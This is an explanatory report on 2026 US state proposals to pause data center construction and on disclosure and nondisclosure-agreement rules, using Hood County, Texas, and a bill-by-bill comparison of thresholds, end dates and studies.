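# State data center pause proposals and disclosure laws in early 2026

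## How data centers get approved, and what a pause or a disclosure rule changes

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and has its own power supply and cooling. Most older ones handle cloud storage, while many of the newest serve artificial intelligence and are far larger. The industry calls these larger sites hyperscale data centers, though states define the term differently, usually by how much power a site can draw.

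By early March 2026, lawmakers in at least 11 US states had introduced bills to pause new data centers, according to a count by the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First in States Newsroom's *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026). During a pause, legally called a moratorium, either officials may not approve new data centers or developers may not build or open them. Many of the same legislatures considered disclosure rules, which require companies or officials to disclose facts about a data center to the state or the public. Supporters argue that a pause allows time to study the effects of data centers and write such rules. Whether that works depends a good deal on which step of the approval process the pause interrupts.

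### One project, five steps

A developer who wants to build a 20-megawatt data center on farmland outside a small town goes through an approval process whose details differ by state. Hood County, Texas, gives a fair idea of how each step can go. Developers have proposed eight data centers in this rural county of 62,000 people southwest of Fort Worth. The Texas Tribune (2026) reconstructed their history from concept plans, lawsuits and hours of recorded meetings.

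The developer starts by buying land, or an option on it, in a private sale that no public body has to approve. The buyer is often a shell company with no other business, so the public deed does not show who will run the servers. In Hood County, the proposals had code names such as "Fort Spunky" and "Project Panther". Five months after the county gave conditional approval to one of them, a 2,100-acre campus called Comanche Circle, nobody had publicly named the company that would operate it.

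The next step is zoning, the local rules on what an owner may build where. A city council or county board decides, usually after a planning commission has reviewed the site plan. This is the most open step, with a published agenda and a public hearing, but residents can only discuss what the application contains. Cuyahoga County, Ohio, has warned its towns to watch for vague project descriptions like "light industrial", according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*. Hood County has no ordinary zoning but reviews concept plans. Of the seven that developers submitted, six included no estimate of power use and two included no estimate of water use.

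The project then needs environmental permits. A state air regulator rules on the backup generators and any gas turbines at the site, while state or local water authorities rule on withdrawals and discharges. The public sees notices and filings that often cover one piece of the project at a time. In October 2025, a sign in the Hood County area announced that an energy company was seeking an air permit for a power plant. Neighbors who had heard rumors of a data center began looking for it after the sign went up. The minutes of a local water district showed that the developer of Comanche Circle had asked for 95 million gallons to fill the system and 150,000 gallons a day after that. The developer later told the Tribune that the number was wrong, and that his three projects together would use less than 50,000 gallons of groundwater a day.

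To get electricity, the developer applies to the local utility or the regional grid operator and joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for permission to connect. A state utility commission may also have to approve the contract or the rate, particularly for a large-load customer, one whose demand exceeds a threshold in state law. The public can usually find out the size of the queue more easily than what is in it. In May 2026 the main Texas grid operator reported requests from large projects totaling 439 gigawatts, five times the highest demand its grid has ever met. Data centers made up about 89% of that. Energy experts doubt that all of these projects will be built. If a utility builds lines for one that isn't, its ordinary customers, the ratepayers, can end up covering the cost.

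On paper, the tax exemption comes last. State legislatures write exemptions into law, and local boards vote on waiving property tax. In Hood County, this step came first. In July 2025, the county's top official asked the commissioners for a nonbinding vote to support "Project Patriot" and express willingness to waive its property taxes. Nobody at the meeting called it a data center. A development official from the city of Granbury could not answer questions about the company because she had signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which officials promise a developer to keep a project's details secret. The commissioners voted 3–1 in favor.

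### What 20 megawatts means

A megawatt (MW) measures how fast a site draws electricity at a given moment. Most bills on data centers have a size threshold in megawatts, below which they do not apply. To compare a threshold with household use, multiply by the 8,760 hours in a year:

20 MW × 8,760 hours = 175,200 megawatt-hours

The average US residential customer used 865 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month in 2024, or 10.38 megawatt-hours a year, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Dividing the data center's annual electricity use by that yearly figure gives about 16,900 households. This is an upper limit because it assumes the servers run at full power all year.

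Maine's legislature later chose a threshold of 20 MW, and New York's governor chose 50 MW, about as much power as 42,200 households use. Both are well below what developers now propose. The grid request for Fort Spunky was 100 MW. Comanche Circle and two smaller projects from the same developer could together draw 3,000 MW, as much as 2.5 million average households use.

### Where a pause can act

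A pause can interrupt the process at any step that requires a public body's permission. In June 2025, DeKalb County, Georgia, stopped handling data center applications for 100 days. The pause covered rezonings, special land use permits, land disturbance permits, building permits, business licenses and certificates of occupancy. A building cannot open without a certificate of occupancy, so the pause could stop a project at any stage from the first application to the start of operation. It did not affect existing data centers. If DeKalb had paused only rezonings, a developer whose land already had the right zoning could have continued.

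States can also intervene at other stages. New York's governor acted through environmental permits in July 2026, which affects projects in every county except those that do not need such a permit. A freeze on grid connections would affect projects regardless of zoning, though a developer with a private power plant might avoid it. A ban on construction applies even to projects that have all their approvals but have not broken ground, and a ban on operation also applies to finished buildings.

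The later in the approval process a pause takes effect, the more projects it affects and the more money their developers have already spent, which leads to lawsuits. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a law firm's briefing for clients, describes a North Carolina developer who spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW site after the county confirmed in a permit that zoning allowed it. The company now argues that it has a "vested right" to build, which a later pause cannot remove. A pause can also raise claims under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. In a 2002 case about Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court left it to judges to decide case by case whether a temporary building ban amounts to a taking.

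Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* suggests lowering that risk by keeping the pause short, applying it only to future applications and allowing exceptions for hardship. This is sensible legal advice, but residents usually start asking for a pause because of a particular project, and a pause that exempts pending applications may well let that project through.

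A city's pause also applies only within city limits, so developers can move to a neighboring area with weaker rules. A data center built there may still raise electricity bills across the utility's whole territory. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, uses this as an argument for statewide pauses.

The law firm Perkins Coie (2026) describes typical local pauses as study periods of 45 days to a year, during which planners draft rules on setbacks, generator noise, substations and who pays for grid upgrades. Some local governments go further. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those larger than 12,500 square feet.

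### What a local government may pause

A city or county has only the powers that its state gives it, and states differ on whether those include the power to impose a pause. Statutes in New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota expressly allow pauses, though Minnesota limits them to one year. Elsewhere officials rely on the "police power", a general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. New York's attorney general accepted that reasoning in 1989, and Louisiana courts have taken a similar view. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected it in 2001, holding that the power to write zoning rules does not necessarily include the power to suspend them. A state can also take the power away, as West Virginia did in 2025 for projects it classes as "high impact" data centers.

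Where local governments have the power to pause data centers, they nearly always have to find that they need the time to study effects or finish new rules, according to Columbia Law School. They must also set an end date. Officials who say they want time to study may mean it, but in many places they would have to say it anyway, because a county that simply wanted no data centers would have a weaker defense in court.

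Texas counties mostly lack the zoning authority that cities have, but an unusual 1999 state law lets Hood County regulate development to protect Lake Granbury and the Brazos River. In February 2026, Dave Eagle, a county commissioner and lawyer, proposed using that law to pause new industrial development for six months while the county studied water, energy and air quality.

Eight hours into the meeting, the county attorney told the commissioners about a letter in which state senator Paul Bettencourt asked Attorney General Ken Paxton to investigate any county that tried to pause development. Bettencourt, a Houston Republican who chairs the Senate's local government committee, wrote that counties "cannot claim any powers" that the constitution or a statute does not expressly confer. The commissioners voted the pause down 3–2.

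The Hood County commissioners rejected a moratorium again later that month, by the same margin. KERA News' *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium* (2026) quotes Kevin Andrews, one of the three opponents, relaying the county lawyers' advice that the legislature "has not granted such authority." This time the commissioners also asked Paxton for a formal opinion. *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* (Love, 2026) reported that they were still waiting in August, and found that data center executives and political action committees had donated at least $448,000 to Paxton's Senate campaign.

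Bettencourt was probably right about the law for most Texas counties. In 2023 the attorney general's office told a county that wanted to keep out solar farms that Texas law gave it no specific authority to do so, and that its powers over roads and public health were unlikely to allow it either. But such opinions do not bind the courts, and the solar case did not involve Hood County's special statute. Robert Paterson, who teaches land use planning at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune in May 2026 that the question was unclear because the state lacked "a good test case." That month Hill County, which borders Hood County, passed a one-year pause, and a developer sued for $100 million. The county backed down within weeks, and the case ended without a ruling.

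Texas cities may pause development for no more than two three-month periods, according to a legal warning to Hill County's commissioners that Lakelander (2026) reported. But they can try to use zoning to keep data centers out permanently, as San Marcos did in 2026.

Hood County's experience bears on the claim that pauses give governments time to write rules, because the county quickly wrote a disclosure rule without one. In March, weeks after the second vote, the commissioners unanimously changed their development regulations to require that concept plans disclose water sources, energy use and environmental effects in detail. They also cut the share of a site that buildings and paving could cover from 50% to 10%. But Matt Long, who helped draft the changes, admitted that the aim was to make them strict enough "so none of them come".

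The county did not adopt a pause, but two developers still sued it over projects that the commissioners had rejected or delayed. In July a judge dismissed a suit that sought automatic approval of two data centers (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*). The developer of Comanche Circle argued in a letter to the county that the county had no power to require a concept plan at all. If that is correct, the disclosure rule has the same legal weakness as the pause.

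### Three kinds of disclosure rule

"Transparency" can refer to quite different laws. Madore (2026) collects examples in *Transparency and Accountability*, a guide for state policymakers from the climate policy group Climate XChange.

Limits on nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) apply mainly to officials. Some bills would forbid NDAs with data center developers, and others would narrow them. In 2025, Pima County, Arizona, adopted a compromise that lets officials negotiate in private but requires the details to be public for 90 days before the final approval or vote. Under a similar rule, Hood County's commissioners would have known what Project Patriot was before any binding vote on it. The vote they held was nonbinding, so it might have gone ahead anyway.

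Rules requiring regular reports on resource use apply to the companies that run data centers, mostly after a site opens. A Virginia bill that failed in 2025 would have required operators to report energy and water use to the state every quarter, for publication on a public website. These reports come too late to affect the approval of the site they describe, but officials in other towns could later use them to check a developer's estimate against what similar sites actually use.

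Advance notice rules apply before a project is approved. Another failed Virginia bill from 2025 would have required developers to notify everyone within half a mile and hold two neighborhood meetings. How much this helps depends on what the notice has to contain. The legal notice on the Hood County fence, for example, was about a power plant.

Companies say secrecy protects them from competitors. Madore accepts this argument for specific technology but not for environmental effects, public subsidies or other burdens on the community, and much of the argument over the 2026 bills concerns which information companies may keep secret. Disclosure rules don't stop construction. A legislature can pass one without a pause, or pass a pause that leaves every NDA in force.

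### The position at the end of 2025

No state had enacted a pause by the end of 2025, but some local governments had. In August, St. Charles, Missouri, became one of the first US cities to do so when it banned data center construction for a year. Three Indiana counties also suspended development in 2025. DeKalb County later extended its 100-day pause to June 2026. In February 2026, the Texas Tribune counted communities in at least 14 states with temporary pauses, which may include a few from the new year. More than 200 environmental groups had also called for a national pause by the end of 2025.

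State legislatures were becoming less eager to attract data centers. Tim Bernard, who tracks data center bills for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group, reviewed 308 of them in the summer of 2025 and found that about 98 (32%) created or increased incentives. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) reports that about 54 of 473 bills (11%) did so in the legislatures sitting in 2026. The comparison is a little rough because the earlier set spans several years and the later one includes some sessions that began in early 2025, so the two may overlap. Both also include some bills in Congress. But the number of incentive bills fell even as the total rose by half, and a significant share of the newer incentive bills reward companies for reducing harm, for instance by capturing waste heat. Only two of the later bills that increased incentives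 had become law by the end of July 2026, one in West Virginia and one in Kansas, both passed in April 2025.

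## The first pause bills, January to March 2026

On March 1, 2026, the construction trade magazine Engineering News-Record reported that states had begun to follow cities and counties in trying to halt data centers. *States Push Data Center Pauses to Buy Time to Gauge Impacts* described pause proposals in seven states, Georgia, Maryland, New York, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Vermont and Virginia. The conditions varied widely, but the magazine wrote that all the bills would "buy time for more discussion" about water use, power use and local electricity costs. Christopher Jordan of the National League of Cities told the magazine that pauses let municipalities work out "what questions to ask", particularly about water.

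The magazine's original article also argued that pauses give governments a chance to pass disclosure laws, and that other towns could use the resulting information to evaluate their own proposals. That passage is gone from the updated article but remains in *States Push Data Center Pauses to Buy Time to Gauge Impacts* (2026), a page on the website of the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), a Washington network of about 600 community organizations that work on fairness in banking, housing and business.

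That page is an extract from the magazine article, not the coalition's own research. The coalition's only contribution to it is a remark by Simon Wang, its specialist on economic mobility, that a better understanding of what data centers could offer depends on more transparent agreements. Wang did not say that anyone needs a pause to get them. The magazine made the link between pauses and disclosure laws, but gave no example of a pause that had led to such a law. Its own reporting on South Dakota counts against that link, since transparency measures advanced there after the pause bills had failed.

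Pause bills were also a small share of the data center bills before legislatures. Six weeks into the year, lawmakers in more than 30 states had filed over 300 bills on data centers, according to MultiState (2026), a government relations firm that tracks state legislation. In mid-March, MultiState (2026) counted 14 bills that would impose a statewide pause, fewer than one in twenty.

Engineering News-Record got several details wrong, including the size threshold in New York's bill. It reported 20 gigawatts (GW), but the bill sets it at "twenty megawatts", a thousandth of that. A pause with a 20 GW threshold would not have stopped any data centers, because all those then waiting to connect to New York's grid totaled 9.5 GW.

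The magazine also credited Jaha Howard, a Democratic state senator in Georgia, with a one-year pause, but his *Senate Bill 436* (2026) would have let developers keep building. It would have suspended new sales tax exemptions for data center equipment for a year and restricted local nondisclosure agreements. Urwin's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* (2026) described the same bill as a construction ban. Georgia's two actual pause bills were both in the House. The "bipartisan team" behind Maryland's bill consisted of four Republicans, whom The BayNet's *Temporary Pause on Maryland Data Centers* names.

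The table below compares the bills as introduced. Most details come from the legislatures' bill texts and summaries. The rows for South Carolina and Wisconsin are based on a list by the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026), a policy research center in New York, and dashes mark details missing from that list.

| State and bill | Lead sponsor's party | Size threshold | What would stop | What ends the halt | Study ordered |
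|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia HB 1012 | Democratic | None | Local construction permits | March 1, 2027 | None |
| Georgia HB 1059 | Democratic | None | Local construction permits | December 31, 2028 | Three-year study by a new commission, due October 1, 2029 |
| Maryland HB 120 | Republican | None | Construction; state and local approvals | A law requiring data centers to have gas or nuclear plants on site | None |
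| Michigan HB 5594–5596 | Republican, with Democratic co-sponsors | None | State and local permits; utility contracts; start of operation | April 1, 2027 | None |
| New Hampshire HB 1265 | Democratic | None | Start of construction | One year after the law takes effect | Environmental study by a legislative committee |
| New York S9144/A10141 | Democratic | 20 MW | State and local permits to site, build or open | 90 days after new state rules, due no sooner than three years | Statewide environmental study; report on utility rates |
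| Oklahoma SB 1488 | Republican | 100 MW | Construction | November 1, 2029 | Water, utility rates, property values and best locations |
| South Carolina H 5526 | — | 5 MW | Local approvals | A law creating a "comprehensive oversight framework" | — |
| South Dakota SB 232 | Republican | 50 MW | Construction and expansion | June 30, 2027 | None |
| South Dakota HB 1301 | Democratic | 20 MW | Construction and expansion | June 30, 2027 | None, but annual public reports |
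| Vermont S.205 | Democratic | Over 100 MW of new AI load | Site preparation, construction and operation | July 1, 2030 | Report by the utility commission, due January 15, 2027 |
| Virginia HB 1515 | Democratic | 1 MW | Final local zoning and site approvals | Pending grid connections completed, or July 1, 2028 | None |
| Wisconsin SB 1061/AB 1099 | — | 100 MW | Operation | Certain conditions met | — |

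The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1515* (2026) states no megawatt threshold and borrows its definition of a data center from the state tax code. The Rockefeller Institute lists the threshold as 1 MW, and a parallel definition in a General Assembly budget item also refers to equipment handling at least one megawatt.

### New York's three-year design

State senator Liz Krueger and assemblymember Anna Kelles, both Democrats, introduced their bill in New York on February 6. Kelles had led the state's 2022 pause on cryptocurrency mining powered by fossil fuels, so legislators were already familiar with the idea of halting a kind of computing while the state studied it. The environmental group Food & Water Watch supported the bill in *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country* (2026), though "strongest" is debatable because Vermont's halt had a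 later end date and Maryland's had no end date or size threshold.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 9144* (2026) would have barred state agencies, local governments and public authorities from issuing new permits "of any kind" for the siting, construction or opening of a data center capable of using 20 MW or more. Developers could still have bought land and joined the interconnection queue. The bill covered both pending and new applications, and according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *New York proposes moratorium on data center permits* (2026), it would also have affected a half-built data center that still needed another permit. Permits already issued would have stayed valid, including those of the more than 130 data centers operating in the state.

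The bill's definition also counted connected or adjacent sites under common control as one data center. A developer therefore could not have avoided the threshold by splitting an 80 MW campus into five 16 MW buildings, each owned by a different shell company.

While permits were on hold, two agencies would have had work to do. The Department of Environmental Conservation would have prepared a generic environmental impact statement, which in New York means a study of a whole class of projects instead of a single one. The statement would have covered the number, size and location of data centers, where their electricity comes from, their effect on household bills, the water they take in and discharge, the farmland they replace and the electronic waste they produce. The department would even have had to report the noise from each data center at regular intervals from its property line out to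 half a mile.

The public would have had at least 120 days to comment on a draft, with a hearing in each of nine regions. The final version could not be issued until at least 18 months after the bill became law. The Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, would have had at most 18 months to report on how data centers affect electricity and gas rates.

The agencies would then have turned these studies into rules. The environmental department's rules would have had to minimize energy use, pollution, noise and water use, and require data centers to get a minimum share of their electricity from renewable sources and storage. The commission would have had to make data centers pay all the costs of serving them, including new power plants and lines and the increases they cause in wholesale electricity and fuel prices. Neither agency could have issued its rules until three years had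 passed, and permits would have resumed 90 days after both had finished.

If the governor had signed the bill on July 1, 2026, it would have taken effect on July 31. The commission's report would have been due by January 1, 2028, which was also the earliest date for the final environmental study. The environmental department could have issued its rules on July 31, 2029, at the earliest. If neither agency had been late, permits could have resumed in late October 2029, three years and four months after the signature.

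The pause would have lasted at least three years, as DLA Piper wrote, rather than the "up to three years" MultiState described. The bill set an earliest date for the rules but no latest date, so any delay in issuing them would have extended the pause. The bill also let the department base its growth projections only on data available when the law took effect, so rules issued in 2029 could have relied on forecasts from 2026.

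Of the early bills, this one had the most thorough plan for studying data centers. It is less clear why the rules had to wait at least 18 months after the studies could be complete, and the legislature later cut the pause to one year. The department would have published a good deal that residents want to know, but the bill had no disclosure rule requiring operators to supply the figures.

Krueger argued that the state needed "breathing room to adopt strong policies", as Urwin quotes her. In a March 2 letter, more than 100 advocacy groups urged Governor Kathy Hochul and lawmakers to pass the bill. A labor-management group for the operating engineers' union opposed it because union members would lose construction work.

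### Three ways for a pause to end

A pause can last until a fixed date, until officials finish a study or a set of rules, or until the legislature passes a new law. If the study or rules are late, a fixed date lets developers start building again even if the state has learned nothing, while a pause tied to that work makes them wait until it is done. A pause that lasts until a new law passes might never end, because the legislature might not pass one.

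Most of the early bills used a fixed date, and several of those ordered no study. South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 232* (2026), which fits on one page, would ban new construction or expansion of hyperscale data centers through June 30, 2027. The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1012* (2026) opens with a finding that the state should pause construction to fully understand the effects of data centers, but it assigned no one to study them. The bill also exempted any permit issued before July 1, 2026, so the halt would have lasted only eight months. Its sponsor, Ruwa Romman, a Democrat then running for governor, told The Covington News that the state had "an obligation to properly regulate and assess" data centers before permanently changing its landscape.

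In Michigan, Jennifer Wortz, a Republican representative and farm owner, argued that communities needed more time to weigh the land, energy and water that a project would use, according to States Newsroom's *Wortz spearheads bipartisan effort to halt data center construction in Michigan* (2026). Six Republicans and four Democrats sponsored the main bill. BillTrack50's *MI HB5594* (2026) summarizes it as a halt on local permits, state environmental permits and the opening of new data centers, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for opening early. Those fines might not have deterred the developers of the 1.4 GW data center planned in Saline Township. A companion bill would probably have been harder to ignore, since it barred the state utility commission from approving electricity contracts and rates for data centers until the halt ended, according to MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 5595* (2026).

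When a bill set an end date for its pause and also ordered a study, the two schedules did not always match. The clearest mismatch is in House Bill 1059, the Georgia General Assembly's *Data Center Impact Assessment and Development Moratorium Act of 2026* (2026). NCEL's *Data Center Impact Assessment and Development Moratorium Act of 2026* (2026) lists Derrick Jackson, a Democrat, as the bill's lead sponsor. The bill would have created a 14-member commission to carry out a three-year study and recommend a statewide zoning ordinance or a model for local ones. The pause would have ended on December 31, 2028, nine months before the commission's report was due on October 1, 2029, so towns could have approved data centers again during that time without the findings the pause was meant to give them.

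New Hampshire's bill had a different problem with dates. Peter Schmidt, its Democratic sponsor, told a House committee that a one-year ban would give lawmakers time to study how data centers affect a small state (Rayno, 2026, *Lawmakers Want to Ban Data Center Construction for a Year*). The text reproduced in *HB1265 (2026) Detail* (New Hampshire Liberty Alliance, 2026) assigned the study to a committee of four legislators and set the deadline for their first report at November 1, 2025, two months before the bill reached the House. This was presumably a drafting error. The final report was due on November 1, 2026, which would have given the committee a few months to work and lawmakers its findings before the ban expired.

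By contrast, the Vermont General Assembly's *S.205* (2026) would have given the state's utility commission until January 15, 2027, to report on AI data centers and recommend rules for them. The halt would have lasted until July 1, 2030, leaving legislators a generous period of almost three and a half years to act on the report. But waiting would have done little harm, because the state had no industrial-scale data centers.

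In Oklahoma, the halt would have lasted until November 2029 while the Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities, studied water supplies, electricity rates, property values and the best places to build. Kendal Sacchieri, the bill's Republican sponsor, argued for it in the Oklahoma Senate's *Senator Sacchieri Files Legislation to Address Unknown Impacts of Data Centers*. Cooper's *Senate Fiscal Summary* estimated that the bill would cost the state $300,000 to $400,000 a year. That cost is small relative to the size of the projects, but the commission could have done the same study without a halt.

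Minnesota lawmakers later proposed a pause on new permits that would last until the state utility commission submitted a comprehensive report, and at least until July 2027. New York's bill made developers wait for the rules as well as the studies. This approach solves Georgia's problem because the pause cannot expire before the work is done, but it also gives an agency that dislikes data centers a reason to work slowly.

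The pauses in the South Carolina and Maryland bills would last until the state passed a new law. South Carolina's bill described that law only as a "comprehensive oversight framework", while Maryland's specified what the legislature would have to pass.

The Maryland General Assembly's *Moratorium on Construction of New Data Centers* (2026) would have banned data center construction until the legislature enacted a law with two requirements. First, every new data center would have to share a site with a new or existing natural gas plant, nuclear plant or small modular reactor. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries would not have qualified. Second, enough new generating capacity would have to be added there to meet all of the data center's needs, so a 450 MW data center next to an existing gas plant would need at least 450 MW of additional capacity at that plant. The ban would have exempted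 projects that already had all their permits.

Kathy Szeliga, one of the four sponsors, argued that Maryland should not approve "massive new energy users" unless they provide or pay for their own reliable power. Food & Water Watch, which supported New York's pause, opposed Maryland's. In *MD House Considering Bill Encouraging Gas & Nuclear to Power Data Centers*, its regional director, Jorge Aguilar, said the state needed "a true moratorium" that would study the effects of data centers. He had a point, because the sponsors had already decided what the rules should be and were using the pause to press the rest of the legislature to adopt them.

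Maryland also casts doubt on the claim that states need a pause to study data centers, because it had already ordered a study without one. A 2025 law required the state's environment department, its energy agency and the University of Maryland's business school to assess the effects of data centers and deliver a combined report by September 1, 2026. The bill's official analysis, the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), describes that study and adds that the pause might lower electricity rates by an amount that nobody could reliably estimate.

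The analysis also reports a warning from the state's consumer advocate for utility customers that data centers kept out of Maryland could still affect its electricity rates. Maryland belongs to PJM, a power grid that covers several states, and the data centers might go elsewhere on that grid and add to its demand. A statewide pause can therefore push data centers across the state's borders, much as a city's pause pushes them outside the city.

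Supporters of pauses can respond to Maryland's example by pointing out that officials can still approve projects during a study, so the largest sites may have their permits before the report arrives. That is a good reason for a pause where many projects are close to approval, but a weaker one in Vermont.

In Virginia, Democrat Irene Shin sponsored a bill to bar local governments from granting final approvals for new data centers until utilities had fulfilled all pending connection requests from data center customers, or until July 1, 2028, whichever came first. The Virginia Public Access Project's *HB1515* (2026) has the official summary. In Virginia Conservation Network's *HB1515 Talking Points* (2026), supporters pointed to the electricity contracts that Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, already held with data centers.

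The bill left unclear whether "all pending requests" meant those on file when the law took effect or those on file at any later time. Under the second interpretation, each new request would have kept the condition from being met. Virginia already had about 568 data centers by Engineering News-Record's count, and new requests were unlikely to stop, so the pause would almost certainly have lasted until 2028.

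### Which projects each bill would have caught

Three hypothetical data centers have been proposed but have not applied for any permits. They would draw 30 MW, 80 MW and 450 MW. Running at full power all year, they would use roughly as much electricity as 25,000, 68,000 and 380,000 average households, respectively. The largest is the size of a real project at a former coal plant in upstate New York, where opponents had gone to court over the local approval.

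Of the 13 bills in the table, nine would have stopped the 30 MW project. Both of Georgia's bills and those in Maryland, Michigan and New Hampshire had no size threshold, and the project exceeded the thresholds in Virginia (1 MW), South Carolina (5 MW), New York (20 MW) and South Dakota's House bill (20 MW). Ten bills would have stopped the 80 MW project, the same nine plus South Dakota's Senate bill, which applied from 50 MW.

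All 13 bills would have covered the 450 MW project, though Vermont's counted only new load for training or running AI models and similar work. A 450 MW data center that used 90 MW for AI and the rest for ordinary cloud storage could have proceeded in Vermont.

A 100 MW threshold, as in Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin, lets a state keep accepting smaller data centers while it studies the largest ones. But several 80 MW projects could together affect the grid as much as one large one. Maryland's consumer advocate similarly complained that the 100 MW threshold in an existing state law on large-load customers excludes many data centers that could still raise other people's bills.

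A bill with no size threshold can cover too many facilities. Georgia's bills defined a data center as a facility that houses working servers and provides cooling, security and data connections. Read literally, that definition could include a hospital's server building. New Hampshire's definition required a "large group" of servers but did not say how large. Rayno reported that Schmidt was worried about mega data centers, but the bill would have applied to much smaller ones too.

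South Dakota senators tried to define hyperscale data centers more carefully. The South Dakota Legislature's *Amendment 232A* (2026) made the 50 MW figure one of four tests, and a data center had to meet at least two of them to count as hyperscale. The others were a building larger than 250,000 square feet, use for training AI models or other large-scale machine learning, and shared premises with "undisclosed end-users". A committee adopted the amendment and tabled the bill on February 18, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 232* (2026).

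The amendment would have changed the outcome for smaller projects. A 30 MW data center that trained AI models for an undisclosed tenant would have met two tests and had to wait. An 80 MW cloud storage site with a named owner and a 200,000-square-foot building would have met only one and could have gone ahead. The test for undisclosed users was an unusual way to encourage disclosure, since naming the tenants could exempt a project from the pause.

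The South Dakota Legislature's *House Bill 1301* (2026) was closer to what Engineering News-Record described because it combined a pause with a disclosure rule, although the reporting requirements did not depend on the pause. The bill would have required operators of data centers of 20 MW or more to file annual reports giving the owner, address, peak power demand, types of customer and plans for closing the site, but not water use. Regulators or the utility's governing board would have published the reports, except for confidential information.

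A bill's effect also depended on how far along a project was. Suppose the 450 MW project had every permit but had not broken ground when a bill took effect. Maryland's bill would have let it continue, and Georgia's would have too if the permits dated from before July 2026. New Hampshire's would have stopped it, because the bill barred anyone from starting construction and made no exception for permitted projects. South Dakota's Senate bill, as introduced, would also have stopped it, but the amendment exempted projects that had all their approvals and grid agreements before July 1, 2026. If the developer had finished the building but not switched on the servers, Michigan's bill would have kept it closed until April 2027.

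### Later bills and the different counts

Lawmakers in other states proposed pauses later in the year. Maine's LD 307, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in April, would have paused data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027. Pennsylvania's HB 2533 would have paused "high impact" data centers of 25 MW or more for three years, ordered new studies and let municipalities prohibit data centers. Minnesota's bills, HB 4888 and SB 4298, set the threshold at 100 MW. All three states' bills would have applied to the 450 MW project, but Minnesota's would not have applied to the 30 MW and 80 MW ones.

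These additions explain most of the difference between the published totals. On March 6, States Newsroom reported a count of 11 states, which are the ones in the table. In June, the Rockefeller Institute counted those 11 plus Maine, Minnesota and Pennsylvania, for a total of 14.

The figure of 15 comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026), a July memo for North Dakota lawmakers, cites that total and names 13 states, including Delaware, with bills to temporarily stop local governments from issuing permits. It discusses New York separately, for a total of 14. The fifteenth is probably Michigan, which had a pause bill but is missing from the memo's discussion of pauses.

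MultiState also counted 11 states in March, but they cannot be the same 11 as in the table, because its total included Illinois, where HB 4172 proposed a pause of just three months. The lists by States Newsroom and the Rockefeller Institute omit both Illinois and North Carolina. North Carolina representatives filed a bill on April 30 that UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for H 1189 (2025-2026)* (2026) describes as a two-year halt on permits for data centers of 100 MW or more. The bill also ordered a study and would have required data centers to submit detailed documentation every year and apply for a certificate to receive their sales tax exemption. With Illinois and North Carolina included, lawmakers in at least 17 states had proposed a pause by July 2026.

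## Bills on secret agreements and community benefit agreements

By August 2026, lawmakers in at least 15 states had introduced bills against nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) for data centers, almost as many as had proposed a pause. The North Dakota Legislative Council lists 13 of them in its July memo, Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) adds Kentucky, and Utah also had a bill. Delaware appears to be the only state that enacted a ban. Florida passed a weaker rule that allows a year of secrecy, and neither state paused data centers before passing its law.

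### What officials promise

Some nondisclosure agreements forbid officials to reveal even that a project exists. The nonprofit newsroom Wisconsin Watch reported that the economic development corporation of Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of 16,000 people, signed one in December 2023 with Balloonist LLC, a shell company for Meta. The agreement mentioned a "project" but not a data center.

In July 2024 the city council voted 12–0 for a predevelopment agreement with a second shell company, and in November it created a special tax district to help fund the site. The agendas and minutes of those meetings did not mention a data center either. The corporation announced a "potential data center project" in February 2025, 14 months after signing the NDA, and Meta did not confirm its involvement until that December. Trent Campbell, who leads the corporation, said that for months nobody knew whether the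 project would go ahead. This explains the early silence, but it does not explain why the project was still undisclosed when the council held its two votes.

Other NDAs are vaguer about what officials have to keep secret, which gives officials who are unsure a good reason to say nothing. In *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*, Huangpu (2026) describes at least eight NDAs that township, county and state officials in Pennsylvania signed for data center projects. Most barred officials from sharing "proprietary" or "confidential" information without specifying what that meant. An agreement between Amazon and the state's economic development secretary covered anything that "reasonably should be considered as confidential."

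Craig High, a supervisor in Anthony Township, refused to sign an NDA that Talen Energy required before meeting him. He told Huangpu that officials who sign can "get sued on either side", by the company if they talk and by the public if they don't. Larry Padora, who chairs the commissioners of Schuylkill County, signed one. The county's lawyer had advised him that it was unenforceable because anyone could request the documents under the state's open records law. Padora still kept Amazon's name to himself until the project was announced, so an NDA can keep an official quiet even if he doubts it is enforceable.

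### Why developers ask for secrecy

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Huangpu that competitors who learn about a site also learn something about a company's business plan, and that the news "can affect land prices." A farmer who knows that Amazon wants the next field can ask for more money, but this justifies secrecy only until the company has bought the land or an option on it.

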